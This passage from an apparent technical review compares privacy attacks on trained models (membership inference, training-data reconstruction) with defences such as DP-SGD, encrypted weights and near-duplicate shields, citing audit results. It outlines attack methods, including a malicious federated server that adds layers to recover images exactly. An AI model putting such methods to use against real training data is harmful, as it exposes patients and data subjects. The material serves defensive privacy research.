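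The models came from federated learning, in which several organisations train on their own data and share only their models with a central server. Four clients trained models to predict which of four colours a soybean's seed coat would be, using 125,767 gene variants. The attacker was a malicious server that could query each client's model but not see its parameters or gradients. One client colluded with the server and revealed which records were its own.

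The attacker had little other data. For each client there was a mixed set of 23 to 95 records, some of which the client had trained on, and a set that no client had used. The mixed sets were far too small to train good shadow models, but a model with over 100,000 inputs trained on so few records overfits easily, which helps the attacker.

NIST trained three versions of each client's model, one without protection and two with DP-SGD, at ε = 200 and ε = 10. DP-SGD clipped gradients to a length of 2, and all the models made 100 passes over the data. The attackers then received 73 new records and had to say which client, if any, had trained on each.

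The winning attack works in stages, a technique called stacking:

1. Train seven simple classifiers on each model's outputs to separate the mixed set from the unused set. The labels are poor, because many records in the mixed set are not members. For the colluding client, only 13 of 23 were.
2. Collect eight numbers for each record: the seven classifiers' membership scores and the model's loss.
3. Train a final classifier on these eight numbers for the colluding client, whose true members the attacker knows.
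4. Adjust the final classifier to each of the other clients, using records known to be non-members.
5. Assign a record to a client only if its score is high for that client and at least 50% above the average score across the clients.

The table compares this attack with the best of seven baselines. It also shows a simplified version of LiRA, which classifies a record as a member if the model has lower loss and higher confidence on it than the averages for unused records. The last column comes from a separate simulation of the federated training that de Carvalho Bertoli ran.

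| Protection | Stacked attack | Best baseline | Simplified LiRA | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 30.1% | 30.1% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.4% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 80% to 85% |
| ε = 10 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 26.0% | 16% to 47% |

Random assignment gets about 19 of the 73 records right (26%). At ε = 200 the stacked attack got 28 right. Guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time, so some information was leaking. The paper acknowledges that the attack's lead over the best baseline could still be chance. At ε = 10 the attack did no better than guessing.

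A second test used only the colluding client, whose 13 members and 103 non-members were all known. Without protection, both the stacked attack and a more careful LiRA found all 13 members at an FPR of at most 3%. At ε = 200 and an FPR of at most 1%, the stacked attack found 4 of the 13 and this LiRA found none. At ε = 10, neither found any.

Four out of 13 is 31%, but with so few members the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 61%. The stacked attack had also learned from the true labels of the same client's other records, which an attacker would not have for an honest client. The version of LiRA that failed used no shadow models. It estimated the normal range of losses from all the unused records together, so it lacked the per-record calibration that makes LiRA strong. Its failure therefore does not show that the full attack would have failed.

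Low accuracy at ε = 10 is the more serious problem for DP-SGD. In the simulation, clients exchanged models 50 times and trained for 1, 5 or 20 passes between exchanges. At ε = 10 the accuracy never exceeded 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing. De Carvalho Bertoli concludes that a developer must choose between a model that leaks and one that doesn't learn.

That conclusion is reasonable for these two budgets, but nobody tested budgets between 10 and 200. The exercise also used the same learning rate for the protected and unprotected models. Settings chosen for ordinary training can work poorly with DP-SGD, so better tuning might recover some accuracy. The exercise shows that DP-SGD leaves real leakage at ε = 200 when data is this scarce, but it included no heuristic defences, so it doesn't show that anything else would do better.

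### Several models trained on the same data

Developers often train several models on the same dataset. A company with labelled faces, for example, might train one model to estimate age, another to recognise gender and a third to classify race. Testing each model separately can understate what an attacker learns from all of them, because each memorises the same people in a slightly different way.

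Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, prove that an extra model can never weaken the best possible attack, since the attacker can always ignore it. If the models leak independently, the evidence adds up: the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which LiRA computes for a single model, are simply summed. In practice the models' leaks overlap. For k models that leak equally, with a correlation of ρ between any two, the paper's formula for the amplification becomes

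k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Three models with independent leaks give an amplification of 3, three whose leaks have a correlation of 0.5 give 1.5, and three identical models give 1, which means no gain.

The joint attack queries every model about the same record and combines features such as the loss and the confidence. A classifier trained on shadow models then uses them to make a single decision. On UTKFace, a set of about 23,000 faces, the best attack on one undefended model had an AUC of 0.793, and the joint attack on three had 0.925. At an FPR of 1%, the joint attack's TPR was 10.5%, compared with 5.1% for the best single attack.

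Huang and colleagues also argue that models for very different tasks leak the most in combination, but the evidence for this is weaker. Adding a model that recognises big noses to a gender model raised the AUC by 0.158, the largest gain of any pair. Much of that gain came from adding a leakier model, since the gender model alone scored 0.521 and the nose model alone scored 0.649. The pair scored about 0.68, only slightly better than the nose model alone.

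They then repeated the face experiment with DP-SGD and a smaller network:

| | No DP-SGD | ε = 635 | ε = 22.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, best attack on one model | 0.740 | 0.533 | 0.514 |
| AUC, joint attack on three models | 0.879 | 0.550 | 0.519 |
| Accuracy, race | 76.6% | 72.0% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy, gender | 89.2% | 86.7% | 86.0% |

The joint attack still outperformed the best single attack, but only slightly. Without DP-SGD, its advantage over chance (0.5) was about 1.6 times the single attack's. The ratio was 1.5 at ε = 635 and 1.4 at ε = 22.7. DP-SGD therefore reduced the leakage from each model but barely reduced the relative gain from combining them. These are averages over ordinary records, so the most exposed people may be less well protected.

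DP-SGD still works as a defence, since the protected models together leaked far less than a single unprotected one. But if a developer trains three models on the same data, the budget for one model understates the joint budget. Under the simplest rule the budgets add up, so three models with ε = 22.7 each have a joint budget of up to about 68.

The Gaussian measure μ gives a tighter total, because the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values for each model. Three models with ε = 8 each have a combined μ of 2.89, which raises the cap on the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 7.7% for one model to 42%.

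A single network that shares most of its layers between the tasks avoids much of the problem, but is less accurate. Without DP-SGD, Huang and colleagues found a joint AUC of 0.799 for such a network, compared with 0.960 for three separate ones. Accuracy for race fell from 75.4% to 62.5%.

### Shuffled batches with the wrong accounting

The reported ε can also be wrong for a single model, because most software shuffles the data while the accounting assumes Poisson sampling, which selects each example independently. Chua and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2024.

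With shuffling, each record in the training set appears in exactly one batch per pass over the data, so an attacker who sees every step knows that the record must have been used in one of them. Poisson sampling leaves the attacker less certain, because a record may appear twice in a pass or not at all.

For example, with the settings of Aerni and colleagues' 88% network, one pass takes about 24 batches, and at a noise multiplier of 0.2 the target record shifts the update by five standard deviations of the noise. Suppose the worst-case attacker flags the record as a member if any batch shows an unusually large shift, with an FPR of 0.1%. After one pass, this attacker detects 86% of members if the data was shuffled and 58% under Poisson sampling. Most of the difference arises because Poisson sampling leaves a given record out of the whole pass 36% of the time.

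After ten passes, the attacker detects more than 99.9% of members with either shuffling or Poisson sampling. The 88% network trained for 200 passes, so the choice between them hardly matters at that budget. It matters when the formal guarantee is strong enough to rely on, with more noise and a small budget. A developer who shuffles should then either use an accountant designed for shuffling or switch to Poisson sampling.

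### Dividing by the batch size

The other accounting error is less obvious. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size, but the standard analysis covers only the sum and assumes the division doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this assumption holds only if the divisor is the same with and without the target record.

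If software divides by the expected batch size, qN, the divisor depends on the number of records, N. Adding one record changes the divisor to q(N + 1), which makes the noise in the update slightly smaller. An attacker can measure the spread of the noise across the model's parameters, and can do so more accurately when the model has more of them.

With n parameters, the attacker can measure the spread to within about 1/√(2n) of its value. The extra record changes the spread by a fraction of about 1/N. The two possibilities are therefore about

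√(2n) / N

standard deviations apart at each step, and √T times as far apart after T steps. The noise multiplier σ does not appear in this formula, so adding more noise does not help.

For a dataset of 4 records and a model with 26,010 parameters, one step is enough to tell the two cases apart with near certainty. For 50,000 records and 1.5 million parameters, the separation is only 0.03 per step but reaches 1.5 after 2,000 steps. This is close to the μ of 1.57 guaranteed for the CIFAR-10 network with 81.4% accuracy. Combining the two gives a μ of about 2.2 and raises the privacy budget from 8 to about 11.

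These estimates assume an attacker who sees every step and knows which records entered each batch. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption in much of their analysis, and distinguish a potential violation of the guarantee from an actual one. Their result is exact when every record enters every batch. Otherwise, the true leakage may be smaller than their corrected guarantee allows.

Software can also divide by the actual size of the batch. The divisor then changes only in the steps that include the target record, but it changes by more because a batch is much smaller than the dataset. Dividing by the actual size also invalidates the standard analysis. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, however, the gap between measured leakage and the claimed guarantee was larger when the software divided by the expected batch size.

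### The audit of Opacus and other code

Wang and colleagues audited four published implementations: DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage. The last three use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. The auditors ran these three on Opacus 0.15.0, which divides by the expected batch size, as the original papers describe. DPSUR uses its own code, which divides by the actual batch size.

Each audit ran a single training step 10,000 times, on either 4 or 5 images from CIFAR-10, MNIST or a similar set of clothing pictures, with a noise multiplier of 10. All four implementations leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The conditions favoured this outcome, because the effect is largest for tiny datasets, and heavy noise makes the claimed guarantee look strong. Audits on large datasets required too much computation.

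For large datasets the paper therefore relies on calculations. With all 60,000 MNIST images, the three implementations that divide by the expected size still had visibly weaker guarantees per step than claimed. DPSUR's upper bound stayed close to the claimed bound.

Opacus has changed the batch size it divides by more than once. According to the paper's version-by-version table, versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size, 0.14 and 0.15 by the expected size, and 1.0 to 1.5.4 by the expected size rounded down to a whole number. However, the paper's introduction dates the rounding to version 1.5.

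Rounding down removes the problem for most dataset sizes but makes it much worse for a few. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, one extra record changes the rounded divisor for only one dataset size in 200, and the standard guarantee holds for the rest. Going from 140,199 to 140,200 records, for example, changes the divisor from 700 to 701. With 1.5 million parameters, the separation is then about 2.5 per step, which makes the guarantee meaningless within a few steps.

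An earlier audit by Cebere and colleagues found that Opacus under-reported ε on small datasets, with about 2.5 measured against 1.2 reported, but that its accounting was accurate on large ones. The audit used models with few outputs, which give the attacker few measurements of the noise, so the two findings are compatible.

Neither the divisor nor the shuffling changes what an outsider can learn from an existing model, so LiRA would still find 2.7% of the canaries in the 88% network. Correcting the accounting barely changes the budget either. Even with 1.5 million parameters, the divisor would raise that network's μ from 81 to about 81.04.

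The divisor also reveals only the number of records in the dataset, which is often public. If two datasets differ by swapping one record for another, they have the same expected batch size and the leak disappears, although a guarantee for swapped records needs more noise.

The correction matters to a developer who publishes a budget of 1 or 8 as a guarantee, because the guarantee may be false. The developer can fix the error without losing accuracy by dividing the noisy sum by a number fixed in advance, without consulting the private data, and adjusting the learning rate to match. Opacus also has a setting that leaves the noisy sum undivided, which matches the standard analysis.

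## Does a large budget stop attackers from reconstructing training records?

A large budget often does stop reconstruction when the training set is large and the attacker knows little about the data beforehand. In a study of medical images, DP-SGD with budgets of a billion or more stopped an attack that recovered every image when training was unprotected, with almost no loss of accuracy. With only ten training images, however, stopping a reconstruction attack took so much noise that accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points.

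In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover a training record they do not have, such as a patient's scan, whereas in membership inference they already hold the record. Prompting a language model until it repeats its training text is a form of reconstruction. Model inversion at prediction time targets a user's query rather than a training record.

### Why reconstruction needs more information

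Finding out whether a record was in the training data takes at most one bit of information, because the answer is yes or no. To reconstruct the record, an attacker has to pick it out from everything it could plausibly be. Finding a four-digit code among 10,000 equally likely ones takes about 13 bits, and a CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits uncompressed. If a model leaks only a few bits about each record, an attacker may therefore be able to tell which records were in the training data but learn almost nothing else about them.

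Whether someone's data was used in training is not always secret. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the example of a social network, where everyone can see who takes part but the photos and messages are private. A developer in that position might accept a larger budget for better accuracy. Hayes et al. used DP-SGD to fine-tune only the last layer of a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without privacy.

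### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to recover the missing one from the model. Their formal definition of protection has three parts:

- The prior, π, describes what the attacker believes about the missing record before seeing the model. It could be a shortlist of ten candidates or a general idea of what faces look like.
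- The success criterion is a measure of error and a threshold η. The attack succeeds if its guess is within η of the true record.
- The bound, γ, is the highest probability of success that the training method allows.

A training method is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for any set of other records and any attack,

Pr[error(true record, guess) ≤ η] ≤ γ,

where the true record comes from the prior.

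The bound depends on κ, the probability that the attacker's best fixed guess would succeed without the model. For a shortlist of n equally likely records, κ is 1/n. If δ = 0, differential privacy limits the attacker's probability of success to γ = κ × e^ε. The limit on membership inference has the same form, with the false positive rate in place of κ. The harder the record is to guess, the larger ε can be before the bound reaches 1 and no longer restricts the attacker.

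Hayes and colleagues obtained a much tighter bound by using the shape of DP-SGD's noise directly. If every record enters every batch, their bound has the same Gaussian form as the limit on membership inference:

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ).

In one test, the target was one of ten images, so a blind guess would be right 10% of the time (κ = 10%). The privacy budget was ε = 4 with δ = 10⁻⁵, or μ = 0.92. The attacker's chance of success is then at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1) + 0.92) = Φ(−0.36), or 36%. The cruder formula, κ × e^ε, gives 10% × 55, which is more than 100% and so sets no limit.

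Their own calculation gave a bound of about 35% for a sampling rate of 99%, and their best attack succeeded about 32% of the time. For each candidate, this attack computes the gradient it would have produced at every step. The attack then subtracts the gradients of the known records from the noisy updates, compares the results with each candidate's gradients, and picks the candidate that matches best overall.

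With ε unchanged and a sampling rate of 1%, the bound fell to about 20% and the attack's success to about 15%. Training took 100 steps, so in 37% of runs the target never entered a batch and the attacker could only guess. Training runs with the same ε can therefore protect a record's contents quite differently.

The Gaussian formula also shows how the attacker's prior knowledge changes the limit. The table uses the same conversion from ε to μ as for membership inference.

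| Budget ε | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | Four-digit code | Sixteen-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 36% | 0.26% | practically 0% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% | 2.0% | practically 0% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 98% | 37% | less than 0.001% |
| 43 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99% | 1.3% |
| 3,600 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

A privacy budget of ε = 43 gives no useful protection against an attacker who has a shortlist of candidate records, but it still protects a random sixteen-digit number well. At ε = 3,600, the worst-case limit on the attacker's success is too weak to protect even the random number.

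### How much a training run can reveal

Whole images contain far more information than a sixteen-digit number, so they can stay protected from reconstruction at larger budgets. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) measures privacy with ρ, which grows much more steadily than ε as noise falls. The CIFAR-10 network that De and colleagues trained at ε = 8 has a ρ of about 1.05.

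Training provably reveals at most ρ nats (1.44ρ bits) of information about a record. If the record consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, the attacker's squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times that of a blind guess. This minimum is 82% of the blind guess's error at ρ = d/10, 14% at ρ = d, and practically zero at ρ = 10d.

They also built an attack on linear regression that succeeds once ρ is well above d, so the limit is nearly tight for that model. If the data vary in only s directions, the transition moves down to ρ ≈ s. This matters for photographs, which have far fewer independent features than pixels because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

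The same accounting gives a rough limit for the high-utility networks of Aerni and colleagues. Each time a record enters a batch, the noisy update reveals at most 0.72/σ² bits about it. The 88% network used σ = 0.2 and 200 passes over the data, which allows about 18 bits per use and 3,600 bits (450 bytes) in total. That is a seventh of the size of an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker probably couldn't recover an exact copy, but 450 bytes could hold a crude likeness. The 91% network used much less noise, and its limit is about 295,000 bits, or 12 times the size of the image. This limit is too high to rule out an exact copy, although attackers with access only to the finished model would learn far less than it allows.

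The earlier paper *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) also gives a lower bound on the attacker's error, but only for unbiased attackers, whose guesses average out to the true record. It acknowledges that real attackers are probably biased, because they can use general knowledge such as the smoothness of photographs.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, removed that restriction. They use the noise and sampling rates to calculate how much information training can reveal, and a sample of images to estimate how uncertain a typical image is. Combining the two gives a minimum error for any attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's pixel error at ε = 8 is at least 71% of the error of the best guess without the model. This minimum falls to 13% at ε = 32 and to zero at ε = 64.

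These limits cover an attacker who sees every training step and knows all the other records. A limit of zero means that the evidence for protection at budgets in the thousands again comes only from the attacks researchers have tried. Even with a limit of zero, the attacker could fail, because the proof is not tight.

### Medical images at a budget of a billion

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, argue for very large budgets on exactly this kind of evidence. They trained models from scratch on three datasets: RadImageNet, a large set of radiology images; HAM10000, about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions; and MSD Liver, scans on which the model has to outline the liver and any tumours. They then compared the risk from three attackers:

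- The worst-case attacker is the one in the differential privacy proof, who needs only to match a known image to the model.
- The relaxed attacker does not know the target image in advance but has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails, and has to decide which has happened.
- The realistic attacker has no access to the data but runs the central server in federated learning and receives the hospitals' gradients. This attacker chooses the network and the training settings.

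Ziller and colleagues calculated upper bounds for the first two attackers and ran an attack for the third. In that attack, the malicious server adds two simple layers to the front of the network and sets the batch size to one. In the first layer, each pixel's gradient is the pixel's value times a number that the server also receives, so without noise the server can recover the image exactly by dividing by that number. They counted an image as reconstructed if a standard similarity score between the copy and the original exceeded 80%.

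| Dataset | Budget ε | Performance | Worst-case bound | Relaxed bound | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 10^12 | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | none | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
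| HAM10000 | 10^9 | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | none | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 8 | 74.7% / 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 20 | 79.1% / 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 10^9 | 91.2% / 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | none | 91.6% / 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Performance on the first two datasets is a correlation between predictions and true labels, where 0% is chance. For MSD Liver, the two figures measure how much the model's outlines of the liver and of the tumours overlap with the true outlines.

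The moderate budgets greatly reduced performance on the smaller datasets. At ε = 20 the liver model was nearly useless at finding tumours, but at ε = 10^9 it did as well as the unprotected model. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, because even a "pinch of privacy" stopped a powerful attack.

Such small amounts of noise work because the attacker has to recover every pixel separately. Suppose a scan has 50,000 pixels. Clipping limits the length of the whole gradient to C, so a typical pixel's share is at most about C/224. The noise in the RadImageNet attack at ε = 10^12 had a standard deviation of 0.054C, 12 times as large. An attacker who already has the scan can instead test for its whole gradient at once, and a gradient of length C is 18 times the standard deviation of the same noise. The noise can therefore prevent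 reconstruction of the scan without hiding that the patient was in the training data.

The attacker could see a lot of information but used it crudely. Each image's score came from its single best copy, and the attack did not combine copies from different passes over the data. Private training on the liver scans ran for 500 passes, and an attacker who could match up 500 noisy copies and average them would cut the noise by a factor of about 22. The attacker also had no knowledge of what scans usually look like, though such knowledge could help remove noise.

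Hayes and colleagues tested an attack that did combine the steps. The attacker knew every record except the target, and every record entered every batch. The attack began to work well between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, far below a billion. This attacker is less realistic, but the result shows how much the safe budget depends on the attack.

Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could come closer to the upper bounds, and that their results do not justify arbitrarily large budgets. They do recommend a very large budget over no protection. Some patients contributed several images to RadImageNet, so the per-patient guarantee is weaker than the stated per-image one.

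### Later responses to very large budgets

Later work supports the case for larger budgets but does not settle how large they can be. According to Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, Cyffers argued in a 2025 position paper that researchers should not dismiss large budgets in favour of defences with no guarantee. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues' own result gives this view some theoretical support, but the safe budget in their result depends on the effective dimension of the data, and a budget of a billion far exceeds that dimension for most images.

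*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* quotes a warning from the developers of differential privacy that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". A model developer can still reasonably add a little noise as a precaution, as long as they don't present it to patients as a guarantee.

Moderate budgets still reduce performance in medicine, which is why the use of larger ones is still debated. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), a network pretrained on ImageNet had an area under the curve of 76.6% at ε = 8.6, against 88.8% without privacy. Pretraining on MIMIC, a medical dataset, narrowed the gap to 85.8% against 90.0%. Lowering ε from about 8 to about 1 reduced the area under the curve by only around two more points in either case, so most of the loss had already occurred by ε = 8.

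### Classifiers trained on ten images

Many developers have far less data than these studies used. They often rely on transfer learning, taking a network pretrained on other data and training only its last layers on their own few images. *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime* describes a 2025 attack on such classifiers, with training sets of 10 or 40 images. The GitHub user tmaciazek published the code.

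The attacker sees the trained weights and knows how the developer trained them, but does not know any of the training images or the random starting weights. The attack has three steps:

1. Train 2.56 million shadow classifiers, each on its own small set of similar images. This is feasible because each one trains very quickly.
2. Train a second network, the reconstructor, to take a classifier's weights and produce an image close to one of the images that the classifier trained on.
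3. Give the reconstructor the victim's weights.

The attack targeted MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. On CelebA, the classifiers learned to recognise one person, and the reconstructor tried to produce that person's face.

A reconstructor can produce a plausible image without learning anything from the victim model, so the researchers also measured the false positive rate, which is how often the reconstructor matched a training image when given random weights instead of the victim's. A reconstruction counted as a match if it was closer to a training image than a threshold based on the distance between neighbouring images in the dataset. With ten training images and a common variant of gradient descent, the attack matched a training image 44.3% of the time on MNIST, with a false positive rate of 2.2%, and 36.2% on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 11.1%.

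The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker had only images from a different dataset. Using CIFAR-100 images with random labels, it matched CIFAR-10 training images 17.1% of the time, with 4.4% false positives.

The researchers then trained the classifiers with DP-SGD. They considered the defence sufficient if the attack's TPR was at most 1.5% at an FPR of 1%. At that level, the reconstructions had lost most of their detail. The table gives the largest budget that met this standard. The noise multipliers are interpolated from the values on tmaciazek's page.

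| Dataset | Training images | Largest sufficient ε | Noise multiplier σ | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 7.2 | about 1.5 | over 30 points |
| MNIST | 40 | 6.0 | about 2.4 | just over 10 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15.5 | about 1.2 | over 30 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 41.8 | about 0.9 | just over 10 points |

The researchers set δ to N^(−1.1), where N is the number of training images, so δ was about 8% for ten images and 1.7% for forty. An ε of 15.5 on ten images therefore gives a weaker guarantee than the same ε on a large dataset with δ = 10⁻⁵.

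### Why the two studies disagree

Dataset size explains much of the difference in accuracy. The batch size was nine for the classifiers trained on ten images and 3,328 for RadImageNet, so the same noise multiplier adds about 370 times as much noise to each update of the small classifier. The RadImageNet model could tolerate much more noise than was needed to stop the medical attack, and lost only three points at ε = 8. Each image also contributes much of what a classifier trained on ten images learns, so any defence that hides a single image will probably reduce accuracy.

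The attackers also had different information. The malicious server saw every gradient but had no medical images of its own. The small-data attacker saw only the finished weights, but its reconstructor had learned from millions of examples how training images shape them. Because it had also learned what digits, objects or faces look like, it needed much less information from the victim model.

The two studies also defined a successful attack differently. The medical study required a close copy of the image, so a blurred scan that still showed a tumour would have counted as a failed reconstruction. The small-data study counted a success rate even slightly above the false-positive rate as a leak. The medical study might have found some leakage at ε = 10^9 by the small-data standard, and some of the small-data reconstructions might not have met the medical standard. Neither study ran the other's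 attack, so a hospital with 40 patients cannot assume that the medical result applies to its data.

### Encrypting the weights instead

Because DP-SGD reduced accuracy so much, the small-data researchers proposed a defence based on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Developers usually use it to protect a user's query, which requires running the whole network on encrypted data and is very slow.

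The proposal reverses these roles. The query stays unencrypted, and the developer encrypts only the weights of the layers trained on private images. The pretrained part of the network runs normally, and only the last layers need encrypted arithmetic. If there is only one such layer, the computer mostly multiplies encrypted weights by known numbers and adds the results, which takes relatively little computation. The output is encrypted, and only a trusted party with the private key can read the classifier's decision.

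Someone who steals the model file or runs the model on their own server learns neither the weights nor the predictions, which blocks every reconstruction attack that relies on them. The classifier keeps its accuracy because training adds no noise.

Encrypting the weights protects against outsiders, while DP-SGD limits what the model contains about its training records. The key holder can still query the classifier and read its answers, and anyone who obtains the key can decrypt the weights and run the original attack. The scheme could suit a hospital that runs its classifier on an outside company's computers and keeps the key. It would not help a developer who wants to publish a model that anyone can use.

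## Do the newer alternatives to DP-SGD protect better?

The evidence does not show that any of the five newer defences below protects better than a well-tuned DP-SGD network of the same accuracy. These defences, proposed or tested since late 2024, change the training, the data or the model's answers. Encrypting a model's weights, by contrast, keeps outsiders away from them but doesn't change what they contain. Three of the five were compared with DP-SGD only at privacy budgets of 300 or less, where DP-SGD loses the most accuracy. The main comparison for the fourth leaves out DP-SGD, and the comparison for the fifth uses very large budgets but tests a different attack. Most of the tests also attack ordinary records instead of the most vulnerable ones.

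### Penalising the parameters that leak most

Privacy-aware sparsity tuning (PAST) aims to shrink the loss gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training records and on other records. In *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning*, Zhang, Hu and Wei (2024) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly each parameter affects this gap. The most influential 20% of parameters accounted for 89% of the total effect, so penalising all parameters equally would mostly restrict those that barely affect the gap.

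PAST therefore works as follows:

1. Train the network normally, for 100 passes over the data in the CIFAR-10 tests.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss gap for every parameter, and divide its size by the average for that layer. The result, γ_i, is 1 for a parameter of average influence.
3. Train for 50 more passes with an extra penalty, and update the γ values along the way.

The penalty is

λ × Σ γ_i^α × |θ_i|,

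where θ_i is the parameter, λ sets the overall strength, and α sets how sharply the penalty concentrates on the leakiest parameters. With α = 1.3, a parameter with ten times the average influence receives a penalty 20 times the average. Penalties on absolute size push parameters to exactly zero, which removes them from the network.

Some of the influence moves to other parameters during this process, but the total falls. In the network's last layer, the average influence was 0.0088 with PAST and 0.0223 with ordinary training. The developer also has to set aside records to represent non-members (10,000 in these tests), which is a drawback when data is scarce.

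With PAST, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.4%, and the AUC of a loss-threshold attack fell from 0.719 to 0.535, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On two other network designs, accuracy rose by about three percentage points. All these networks were far less accurate than a good CIFAR-10 model, partly because each trained on only 10,000 images.

Zhang and colleagues ran DP-SGD with 80 combinations of budget, clipping threshold and δ, and reported the most accurate one. Its AUC was 0.512, so they concede that DP-SGD protects better, but with a substantial loss of accuracy. The sweep stopped at ε = 300 and did not vary the batch size, the learning rate or the length of training, although De and colleagues had shown how much such choices matter. With an AUC that low, DP-SGD could have given up much more privacy for accuracy, and a fair test would have raised the budget until the two methods were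 equally accurate.

The loss-threshold attack also overstates how well PAST protects, because it relies on the gap that PAST minimises. An attacker who holds the parameters can use other signals. One attack, which averages the gradient that a record produces, had an AUC of 0.796 against PAST, higher than the loss attack's 0.719 against the undefended network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also ran LiRA with 32 shadow models, and PAST did better than the other heuristic defences. They did not include DP-SGD in that test.

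They did test vulnerable records, following the advice of Aerni and colleagues. They attacked the undefended network and took the 500 training images with the highest membership scores as canaries. At an FPR of 5%, the attack's TPR on these images was 34.4% with PAST and 50.0% with RelaxLoss. The two defences gave nearly the same accuracy.

This test is lenient. Results on the 500 most vulnerable images understate the worst case, as Aerni and colleagues found. Choosing those images by attacking the undefended network also misses any record that PAST leaves more exposed. The test uses an FPR of 5%, which is 50 times the usual 0.1%, and it again omits DP-SGD. PAST takes little compute and can improve an already trained model, but this evidence gives no reason to prefer it to DP-SGD.

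### Hiding a record among near-copies

The most striking result against DP-SGD comes from a study with a different purpose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, asked whether membership inference can prove that a particular article or image was in a model's training data, as a copyright dispute might require. They found that near-copies of a record can make it look as if it was in the training data when it wasn't, and that deliberately adding near-copies can hide whether the original was there, an effect they call a shield.

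The main experiment added eight slightly shifted or otherwise altered copies of each of 48 CIFAR-10 images, with the same label. Every model trained on the copies, but each original was included for only some models. For the 24 more vulnerable images, the attack advantage fell from 0.55 to 0.11, while test accuracy stayed at 90%. The advantage is twice the distance between the AUC and 0.5, so 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect attack.

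The shield works because a model learns less and less from each further copy of the same thing. In a simplified mathematical model of this effect, the share of the original's influence that remains after k copies is

λ(1 + λ) / ((k + λ)(k + 1 + λ)),

where λ measures how slowly the learning levels off. Liu and colleagues estimated λ at about 3.5, which leaves 64% of the influence after one copy and 11% after eight. The fit to their measurements was only moderate. Heavily altered copies barely helped, and copies with the wrong label raised the advantage by 0.24.

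Their adaptive attacks were more thorough than those on any other defence in this group. One attacker trained shadow models that included the near-copies, and another also queried the copies themselves. At an FPR of 1%, the shield cut the TPR of the strongest of these attacks on the vulnerable images from 24% to about 1%, which is no better than guessing.

For comparison, they trained DP-SGD networks and attacked the same kind of vulnerable images:

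| Training | Test accuracy | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 0.55 |
| Near-copy shield | 90% | 0.11 |
| DP-SGD's network without privacy | 80% | 0.37 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 64 | 68% | 0.31 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 16 | 62% | 0.23 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 57% | 0.21 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 51% | 0.24 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 30% | 0.27 |

The DP-SGD baseline in Liu and colleagues' study is weak. Its training set-up lost ten points of accuracy before any privacy protection was added, so no budget could have brought it to 90%. The set-up alone also lowered the attacker's advantage from 0.55 to 0.37, so part of DP-SGD's apparent protection comes from the set-up. At ε = 8, the baseline reached 57% accuracy, while De and colleagues had already reached 81.4%. Liu and colleagues tried a shortened version of De and colleagues' recipe, which also reached 57%, and they say the full version would take too much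 computation for a study with dozens of models. They tested budgets only up to 64, while Aerni and colleagues reached 88.3% accuracy at a budget of about 3,600.

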